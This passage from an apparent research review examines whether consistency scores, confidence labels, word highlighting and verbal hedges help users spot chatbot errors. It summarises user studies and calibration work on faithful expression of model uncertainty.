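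Some of Lee's participants were close to the first of these situations. They weren't free to search, and when they noticed a conflict, they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already believed. Showing several answers is more likely to help if users also get something that can settle a conflict, such as a link, a calculation or a label they can read. If a blind person gets two conflicting descriptions of the dose on a medicine bottle, they have a good reason to call a sighted friend, even though they can't tell from the descriptions which dose is right.

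Conflicting answers can also let people believe what they like. One of Lee's participants thought their original guess might be correct because one of the two passages matched it. In the Harvard study, a participant who had asked about work-life balance trusted ten answers more than one because they would always find something to approve of among the ten. This does little harm when someone is choosing a café or looking for ways to organize their week, but it is more dangerous when someone asks whether a symptom needs a doctor and one of three answers is no.

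Showing a second answer only when it conflicts with the first could avoid false reassurance. Mishra and colleagues suggest something similar for their partial verdicts, because visible agreement led people to accept more errors. But people in their study ignored the conflicts they saw, so the display would also have to explain why a conflict matters. Regular users would also learn that a second answer means a conflict, and they might then assume that a single answer means the chatbot checked and found none.

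No experiment described here tested that design, and none combined unedited samples from one chatbot, a range of questions, the freedom to look things up, and a count of how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Swoopes and colleagues used real samples but measured people's impressions, while Lee and colleagues measured what people accepted but used edited passages about a single fact.

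## Do consistency scores, confidence labels and highlighting help people find errors?

Few people compare chatbots' answers without being asked to. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. To check an answer, people most often looked for more information online or read the chatbot's sources. The two least common checks were comparing several chatbots and asking a chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday questions such as recipes.

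Software could compare the answers for users and show only the result, as a percentage, a label or a highlight on doubtful words. A consistency indicator shows how far repeated samples agree. A confidence indicator shows an estimate, made on any basis, of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers have tested many confidence indicators on users, but hardly any based on repeated samples, so most of the results below may not hold for consistency indicators.

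### What "85%" can mean

A chatbot might show "85%" next to the year it gives for a bridge's opening. That number could come from at least three different calculations.

| What the software does | What "85%" means | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts how many samples agree | 17 of 20 samples gave this year | The model may repeat the same wrong year |
| Reads the token probability | The model gave this token a probability of 85%, given the words before it | A choice between synonyms lowers it, and an early mistake can make later words look certain |
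| Asks the model for a rating | The model wrote "85%" when asked how sure it was | The rating is generated text too, and may be too high |

A consistency score is itself partly random because it depends on which answers are sampled. If a model gives year A 70% of the time, a score based on ten samples will be 90% or higher about 15% of the time, and 50% or lower about as often. Two people who ask the same question could therefore get the same year with different scores.

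A token's probability depends on the words before it. In the tomato example, the model starts with "Yes" 24% of the time and continues with "they" in half of those cases. Once it has written "Yes, they", the words "keep longer there" are almost certain. The average probability of the five words is about 75%, but the model would give this answer only 12% of the time. A word's probability can also be lower because the model could have used a near-synonym, as in the Calvino example. In interviews for *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), one of five language model users mentioned the choice between "footballer" and "football player".

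None of these numbers is automatically the chance that the answer is right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes this point about agreement between samples. To make "85%" mean an 85% chance of being right, developers have to check the chatbot's answers to many questions against the correct ones, then adjust the scores until about 85% of the answers scored 85% are right. The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy is called calibration. A score that is well calibrated for trivia questions may be badly calibrated for medical ones.

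Users also read their own meanings into confidence scores. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, some with scores of 85% or 30%. Some participants took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the hour-long interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact.

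These interpretations call for different behavior. If an answer contains ten facts and 85% is the share that is accurate, the reader should expect one or two errors and look for them. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, there will usually be no errors to find. Someone who believes the chatbot has already checked the answer has no reason to look for any. Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but Warren and colleagues don't report anyone interpreting the percentage as agreement between repeated answers. A consistency score labeled only "confidence" would probably leave most users guessing what it means.

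### Showing where samples agree

Cheng and colleagues built RELIC, an interface that shows how well a chatbot's answers to the same question agree, in more detail than a single score can. The people they interviewed had generated up to five answers to a question and found them hard to compare. One said that even with ten answers they would pick three at random. RELIC displays one answer and uses the others to check it.

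The software first splits the answer into separate claims. For example, "Rodrigo is a Spanish footballer" becomes "Rodrigo is Spanish" and "Rodrigo is a footballer". It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", looks for the answer in every other sample, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then draws a small bar above the claim's keyword in the text. Blue shows the share of samples that support the claim, orange shows the share that contradict it, and empty space shows the share in which the software found nothing on the subject. Clicking the bar shows the alternatives and the sentences they came from.

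Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone. One noticed that the samples gave different dates for his entry into an inventors' hall of fame, all after 2000, and changed "2007" to "2000s". When most samples left out a claim, some participants deleted it, while others kept it if nothing contradicted it.

Participants could also edit the text and watch the bars change. One said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." This reaction is a little worrying, because the bars turn blue when the text agrees with the model's other answers, which may all be wrong. Cheng and colleagues warn that consistency doesn't guarantee truth, and three participants also wanted evidence from outside the model.

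On average, people rated the tool 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use, but only 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. The study had no comparison group and used only one biography, so it shows how people work with a consistency indicator but not whether the indicator helps them find more errors.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether these features help ordinary users find errors. In *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025), 2,976 people made 14,880 judgments of how similar pairs of answers were. Developers can use these judgments to make a consistency score match what people regard as the same answer, but the participants weren't using a score to decide what to believe. The closest is a study by Chen and colleagues, in which blind people caught more errors when a tool told them where nine image descriptions agreed and conflicted. The tool combined three companies' models and gave the conflicting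 details themselves, so a score alone from one chatbot might help much less.

A consistency indicator can also miss errors that a model repeats. When all ten of GPT-5 mini's verdicts on a business hypothesis agreed, they were still wrong 16% of the time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. Semantic entropy measures how widely samples differ in meaning, and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. People often get these questions wrong too, so a consistency score would help least where users are least likely to notice an error themselves.

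### Effects on right and wrong answers

Experiments with other confidence indicators better show how people respond to a score or highlight. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 US adults, nearly all of them graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

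One group saw no indicator. A second saw a bar with the model's own rating of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for and against it, each with a rating. The fourth saw the answer with its words shaded red, darker where the token probabilities were lower. None of the displays used repeated samples.

| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers |
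| --- | --- | --- |
| No indicator | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% without an indicator. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the answer was right or wrong. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as safe, and there were enough of them to make the whole answer look reliable. With the other two displays, overall agreement changed by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

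No indicator improved people's decisions. People were right 65.7% of the time without an indicator and 61.7% to 64.8% with one. Two indicators, the single score and the diagram, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, and the diagram lowered it more. Lower confidence can be useful if it leads people to check, but people who saw the diagram checked less often. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without an indicator, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

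They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, like the interviewee who thought a confident chatbot had already done the work. This barely reduced the accuracy of their decisions, perhaps because checking didn't help much in this study. One participant who described searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results got only half the questions right.

Two of these three displays used the model's ratings and one used token probabilities, and each had its own layout. The results therefore can't show whether word-by-word detail is harmful in itself or whether this way of shading words was poor.

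### A label with no information in it

Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave five times the correct starting dose.

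The screenshot showed either no indicator or one of five: a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, icons for sources, or those icons together with confident or doubtful wording. People rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

People who saw a confidence indicator gave answers shown with high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. This difference is small, about 0.16 standard deviations. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator affected people's judgment about as much as the correctness of the answer did.

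High and low confidence indicators appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they gave no information about which answers were right. They changed people's ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. This shows that people follow a confidence indicator slightly even when it is uninformative, but not how well they would do with an accurate one. If high confidence had appeared mostly on right answers, the same slight tendency would have helped them a little.

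The type of indicator made little difference either. Before people learned the truth, those who saw high- or low-confidence labels trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. Ratings from people who saw an indicator often didn't differ reliably from those of people who saw none. Whatever the display, people rated medical answers lower on accuracy and trust than other answers, although health was the subject on which survey respondents most wanted to know how confident a chatbot was.

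Once people knew whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94. This is only limited evidence against the indicators, since people who know whether an answer is right no longer need them. In everyday use, people often act on an answer without finding out whether it is right.

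Trust fell most sharply when an answer marked as high confidence turned out to be wrong. In the interviews, one person had said that such an error would probably make them stop using AI. If a chatbot often marks wrong answers as reliable, people could lose the trust that makes them look at the marks, though participants saw only one answer each and didn't have to act on it.

### Following less advice of every kind

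Another experiment, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), measured whether people changed their answers after reading advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after reading the advice. They received a small bonus for correct answers. On the logic questions, half the advice was wrong.

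One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. Another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, in red if the token probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between 37% and 61%. A third saw the plain advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it. The last group saw an argument that didn't state the answer it supported, so they had to work it out. The table covers only logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

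| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, from 56% to 38%. It also seems to have made people reject more good advice, although that change was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues used a ratio to measure how well people told good advice from bad. It was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.35 with highlighting, a difference that could easily be chance. People may have avoided errors mostly by following less advice.

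People who saw the advice with highlighting gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about whether to follow it than after making the right one. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlighting did.

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, to 1.62. Every answer carried the same disclaimer, so it couldn't have shown people which answers were wrong. It might have led them to read the arguments more carefully. Or the result might be chance, because there were only two logic questions and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars of beans. In that task, highlighting lowered the share of people who adopted good estimates almost in full, from 47% to 30%.

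### When highlighting improved decisions

The best result for highlighting comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose vehicles for a delivery business. For each pair, the better choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The final pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Only 47% of those using the model chose correctly for this pair, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

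A second experiment tested highlighting with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3. A third saw plain answers, a third saw measurements marked in red if the token probability was 50% or less, and the rest saw the same red marks plus green ones for higher probabilities. All three groups did well on the first two pairs, where the model was usually right. On the last pair, where the model usually gave a wrong figure at first, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green.

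The red marks seem to have prompted people to ask again. Among those with highlighting who began by asking for the whole comparison in one question, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did on the last pair, when it was wrong. A designer would want this pattern, because people checked more when there was an error to find.

The researchers made both the highlighting and the second query unusually reliable. Their hidden instructions gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. Red marks therefore appeared mostly on errors, and a second query usually returned the right figure. With an ordinary chatbot, the second answer might only be another sample from the same output distribution. Even under these favorable conditions, more than 40% of the people with highlighting made the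 wrong choice. Few correct figures were marked red, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much correct information people would reject because of false alarms.

A smaller study supports the idea that accurate highlighting can help. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions using AI-written answers about a fictional company. The researchers had planted errors in many of the answers. GPT-5 compared every sentence with the company's documents and marked the suspicious ones. Participants could open the same documents with a click.

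Participants got 78% of the quiz questions right without highlighting and 84% with suspicious sentences highlighted in one color. They got 88% right when sentences that contradicted the documents were a different color from sentences that the documents didn't support, and 87% with short explanations added. The differences among the three kinds of highlighting could be due to chance. Quiz accuracy is a rougher measure than error detection, since participants could find an answer in the documents without judging what the AI had written.

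### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is how well the marks matched the errors. In the company study, GPT-5 marked all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. When Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in a follow-up test, participants were less accurate on the quiz. That test was exploratory, but it is the most direct evidence here that people do worse when a highlight is wrong.

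In the less successful experiments, the marks were less reliable signs of whether an answer was correct. Villavicencio and colleagues left the model's scores uncalibrated and note that such scores are often too high when the answer is wrong. Bo and colleagues controlled which answer the advice recommended, so the token probabilities may have been only weakly related to whether that answer was right. Warren and colleagues deliberately made the indicators unrelated to correctness.

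More useful highlighting may need a better signal than token probability. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-written code by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the parts a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts with low token probabilities. Another option is to compare the answer with documents, as Kamei and colleagues did, but this requires documents that contain the answer.

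Whether highlighting helps also depends on the task. In the car experiment, the red mark was on a measurement that could decide the choice, so it was obvious what to check. The medical answers had shading on words throughout the text, and some participants called it "visual noise". On a logic question, the mistake may be in a step that the model expressed in predictable words, so highlighting unlikely words would direct the reader to the wrong place.

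The successful experiments also gave people an easy way to check whether a marked claim was true, through a second query or a document on the next screen. The people answering medical questions could search the web, but many lacked the knowledge to interpret what they found. Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside sources, so participants had only their own reasoning to rely on.

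The car and company studies had accurate highlights, specific facts and easy checking, while the medical study had none of these. No experiment here varied all three factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. A useful next experiment would keep the questions and highlights the same and change only how easily people could check the answers.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that picks out doubtful parts of a long answer, puts the most important first, explains each concern and suggests what the reader could do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and a simpler display of confidence cues to verify text when they had time or effort for only some of the checks. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study was small, but it suggests that people benefit from guidance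 on what to check as well as from knowing that a passage is doubtful.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to which of these displays work. Kamei's participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, although explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people liked a design that colored every phrase according to a factuality score. With this design, they trusted the model more and felt that the answers were easier to check. Villavicencio's participants made mostly favorable comments about the diagram of reasoning steps, but they did the least checking when they used it.

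## What happens when the chatbot says how sure it is?

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, without a score or highlighting, as in "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge opened in year A." Researchers call this verbalized uncertainty, and a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I think" or "probably", is a hedge. Hedges take almost no extra computation to produce and work in any interface, including one that reads answers aloud. They help only if the model uses them when its answers are doubtful and people respond by rejecting more wrong answers without rejecting as many more right ones.

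The chatbot's hedging can also vary between answers to the same question, so one person might read that the bridge "opened in year A" and another that it "probably opened in year A".

### Checking a stated confidence

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and adds "I'm 90% sure" to 60 of its answers and "I'm 60% sure" to the other 40. It gets 48 of the 60 right (80%) and 24 of the 40 right (60%). It is well calibrated when it writes "60%" but overconfident by 10 percentage points when it writes "90%". Researchers often average these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would score 0.

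The same chatbot could reach 0 by writing "I'm 72% sure" after every answer, because it got 72 of the 100 right. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that good calibration has distracted researchers from this problem. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They therefore prefer that a model hedge its doubtful answers rather than withhold them.

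Models have been reasonably well calibrated for years under the right conditions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that the largest models it tested assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions, though these were internal probabilities that a user wouldn't see. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash well calibrated on graduate-level science questions and school mathematics. But the models didn't act on their confidence when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, and they answered questions they should have declined.

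### Matching the words to the spread of answers

Calibration is how well the confidence a chatbot expresses matches how often it is right. It doesn't show users whether the chatbot might have answered differently. For that, the confidence has to match how consistent the chatbot's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and researchers call an answer faithful if the two roughly match. For example, if a chatbot is asked ten times when a bridge opened and gives the same year in only six answers, an answer that states that year without hedging is not faithful.

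Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to score this. For each of the *n* claims in an answer, the software estimates *d*, how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by its wording. It also estimates *c*, the share of other samples that don't contradict the claim. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

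A chatbot might answer, "The bridge has three stone arches and opened in year A." Every sample agrees about the arches, so that claim has no gap. The date sounds certain (*d* = 1), but only six samples in ten support it (*c* = 0.6), which leaves a gap of 0.4. The average gap for the two claims is 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8. A hedge on the date that readers take to mean "about 60% likely" would raise the score to 1. A hedge on the arches would lower it, because the measure penalizes too much doubt as well as too little.

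A faithful answer can still be false. If the bridge opened in year B and all ten samples give year A, the faithful answer is "I'm sure it was A." A perfectly faithful version of GPT-5 mini would have given most of its wrong verdicts in the Washington State test with full confidence, because it repeated them every time. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can remove them. Faithful wording would, however, give users a clear meaning for expressions of confidence. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

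### Can models describe their own spread?

In early tests, chatbots' wording was a poor guide to how consistent their answers were. Yona and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT and Gemini models factual questions and drew 20 more answers to each question to measure consistency. They scored how well each model's wording matched its consistency, weighting every level of consistency equally, so a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. With ordinary instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they didn't hedge at all. When told to express their uncertainty, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set of questions and GPT-4 reached 0.63, but most scores barely changed. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

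In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. Longer instructions that told the model to reflect on its own confidence helped more, raising faithfulness by up to 61%. Two methods designed to improve calibration against the truth made faithfulness much worse, often lowering scores from above 0.5 to below 0.25, so developers can't assume that improving one will improve the other.

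These scores are rough, because another language model rates how certain each claim sounds. In Liu and colleagues' checks, its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67. That is good enough to compare models, but not to predict exactly how certain a particular sentence will sound to a reader.

A single hedge also leaves out the other possible answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, wanted models to summarize their whole output distribution in a sentence, as in "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille." To test a summary, they hid one word in a new answer from the model and had a second model guess it, once using the summary and once using 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the guesses should be the same.

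Models generally couldn't write such a summary directly. Asking a model to list all the possible answers, or to reason about them first, did no better overall than taking its most likely answer, and models trained to reason did no better either. The results for Qwen2.5 72B show why. Its samples gave more than one answer to 46% of the questions, and its single most likely answer left out this variation every time. But when it reasoned about the alternatives, it gave several answers to another 36% of the questions, even though its samples all agreed on those.

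A chatbot can describe fairly well which answers it could give and how likely each one is, but it seems to need samples of those answers first. When the software drew 10 or 20 samples and had the model summarize them, the summaries were about as good as ones that people wrote from the same kind of samples. The summaries included the right answer 76% of the time, while the single most likely answer was right 71% of the time. With ten samples, the method took 3.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

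Models can generally describe distributions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models could describe fairly accurately, in a single reply, how people's answers to a survey were spread. But when the same models answered the survey repeatedly, they tended to keep giving one answer. A chatbot that says "opinions are divided on this" may be describing what people think, which doesn't indicate what its own next answer would be.

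### Newer models and better training

Newer models might use hedges differently from people but consistently enough that a careful reader could learn what each one means. If GPT-5 wrote "perhaps" only when nearly all its samples agreed, the word would mislead new users but inform those who knew the pattern. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average agreement between samples for each hedge that a model used.

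For GPT-5, these averages from one set of questions predicted the agreement behind a hedge with a typical error of 11 percentage points on similar questions and 26 points on different kinds of question. A user who learned how much agreement "probably" indicates in GPT-5's trivia answers would therefore often be wrong about how much it indicates in its science answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but mostly because its samples agreed to nearly the same extent whichever hedge it used. The order of its hedges from weak to strong also changed a lot between sets of questions.

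Models were better at separating hedged sentences from unhedged ones than at choosing between hedges. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings of phrases on two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.88 when "no hedge" counted as a phrase, but only 0.27 when it didn't. It may therefore be reasonable to treat a hedge from a recent chatbot as a weak warning, without reading much into whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly".

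GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 are newer than these models and may do better. But in November 2026, the literature review in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* still described hedges as common in models' answers but an unreliable guide to the models' certainty. The measure may also need to change for models that reason before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these models' levels of agreement often fall within a narrow range, which distorts the usual average. It proposes a corrected version that also scores each step of the reasoning.

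Yona, Geva and Matias suggest two reasons why models overstate their certainty. Models learn from text that rarely expresses doubt, and the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant tends to make it more overconfident. Another cause may be that a model tends to justify whatever answer it has begun, as in the tomato example.

Training can help a model express its uncertainty more accurately. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took a model's own sampled answers, added hedges that matched how much the samples varied, and trained the model on the result. The model's hedges then matched this variation more closely, without changing which answers it gave. However, the right hedge depends on the model's current knowledge, so training examples go out of date as the model learns.

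In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to give each sentence a confidence score, rewarding scores that matched the agreement between sampled answers. The models earned a larger reward if they also correctly predicted how good their scores would be. Another model then rewrote the answer, turning the scores into hedges suited to the reader. This method improved on ordinary training by up to 63%, and the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data. People nearly always preferred the resulting wording to that of the best earlier method, but they were judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, so their preference doesn't show whether the hedges help readers find errors.

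### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The most informative experiment on how people respond to hedges is in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot, changed slightly, and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

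One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The last group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

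| What the group saw | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers and made more correct decisions than people who saw no hedges. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects in the same direction, but none were significant. The two groups that saw hedges did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the results don't show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The AI was right only half the time, which helps explain why the group with no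 AI did best.

Kim and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately to see whether hedges helped people spot errors. The table shows how often people agreed with each kind of answer when that particular answer had a hedge and when it didn't.

| Wording of the hedges | Right, no hedge | Right, hedged | Wrong, no hedge | Wrong, hedged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
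| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and with right answers by 3. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones. The first-person wording therefore seems to have made people more selective, while the impersonal wording made them more cautious about all answers. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the group averages.

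Hedges placed at random still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, most likely because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using a web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Looking up an answer gives people a chance to find an error, and they will usually return to the answer if it was right.

First-person hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw these hedges on some answers agreed with 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. The figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is approximate. If the effect is real, hedging some answers could make people read a chatbot's other answers more carefully.

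People in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. One found the AI "very non-committal". A company that chose a wording based on how much people liked the product would probably pick the impersonal one, although people made more correct decisions with the first-person one.

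No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment. The closest successor is the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, which used scores and shading instead of hedges. The scores and shading didn't improve people's decisions.

### What people think the model knows

Kim's hedges were random, so the experiment couldn't show how much people would gain if a chatbot hedged the answers most likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to showing this. Its 301 US participants read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

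The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed very little about which answers were doubtful. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

A second experiment varied both the hedge and the length of the explanation. Some people read only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", while others read explanations that were typically 64 to 115 words long. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. So even when an answer opens with a hedge, the long, fluent text that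 follows can make readers more confident in it.

"I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the chatbot's answer, "I am sure" raised it, and "I am somewhat sure" fell in between. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgments in which the two happened to match. In those judgments, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

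But their decisions didn't improve. In the multiple-choice part, people also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate in the selection with matching hedges. Most participants weren't experts, and they had to rely on their own knowledge and the model's explanation. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who can't find a better one. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why even random hedges helped them.

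### Hedges next to a source

Many chatbots now express uncertainty and also link to sources, which give people a way to check an uncertain answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot with six people. Participants read a chatbot's answers to obscure quiz questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and some began with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants couldn't search elsewhere.

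People opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the unhedged ones. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. Overall, a hedge lowered acceptance from 63% to 57% when the source supported the answer and from 60% to 50% when it didn't. A designer would want this pattern, because the hedge led people to check the source and they used what they found to decide.

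With six people, the result could easily be chance. The published figures imply that people who did not open the source accepted nearly all the answers with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one. The two rates shouldn't have differed, because people can't respond to a source they haven't read. Sohn and colleagues also don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. An irrelevant source doesn't make an answer false, so some of the answers people rejected may have been right.

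Kim's much larger experiment found no significant difference in how often the groups opened links. The laboratory setting and the single, prominent button may have made Sohn's participants more willing to check than people are at home.

### Do people understand what a hedge means?

One person may take "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another 85%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) acknowledges that people's readings of hedges vary substantially and suggests treating each phrase as a range of probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a dictionary of this kind, which a chatbot could use to choose phrases that most people read in a similar way. Three small language models produced the dictionary's ratings, using human ratings as examples, so it may not capture how much real readers disagree.

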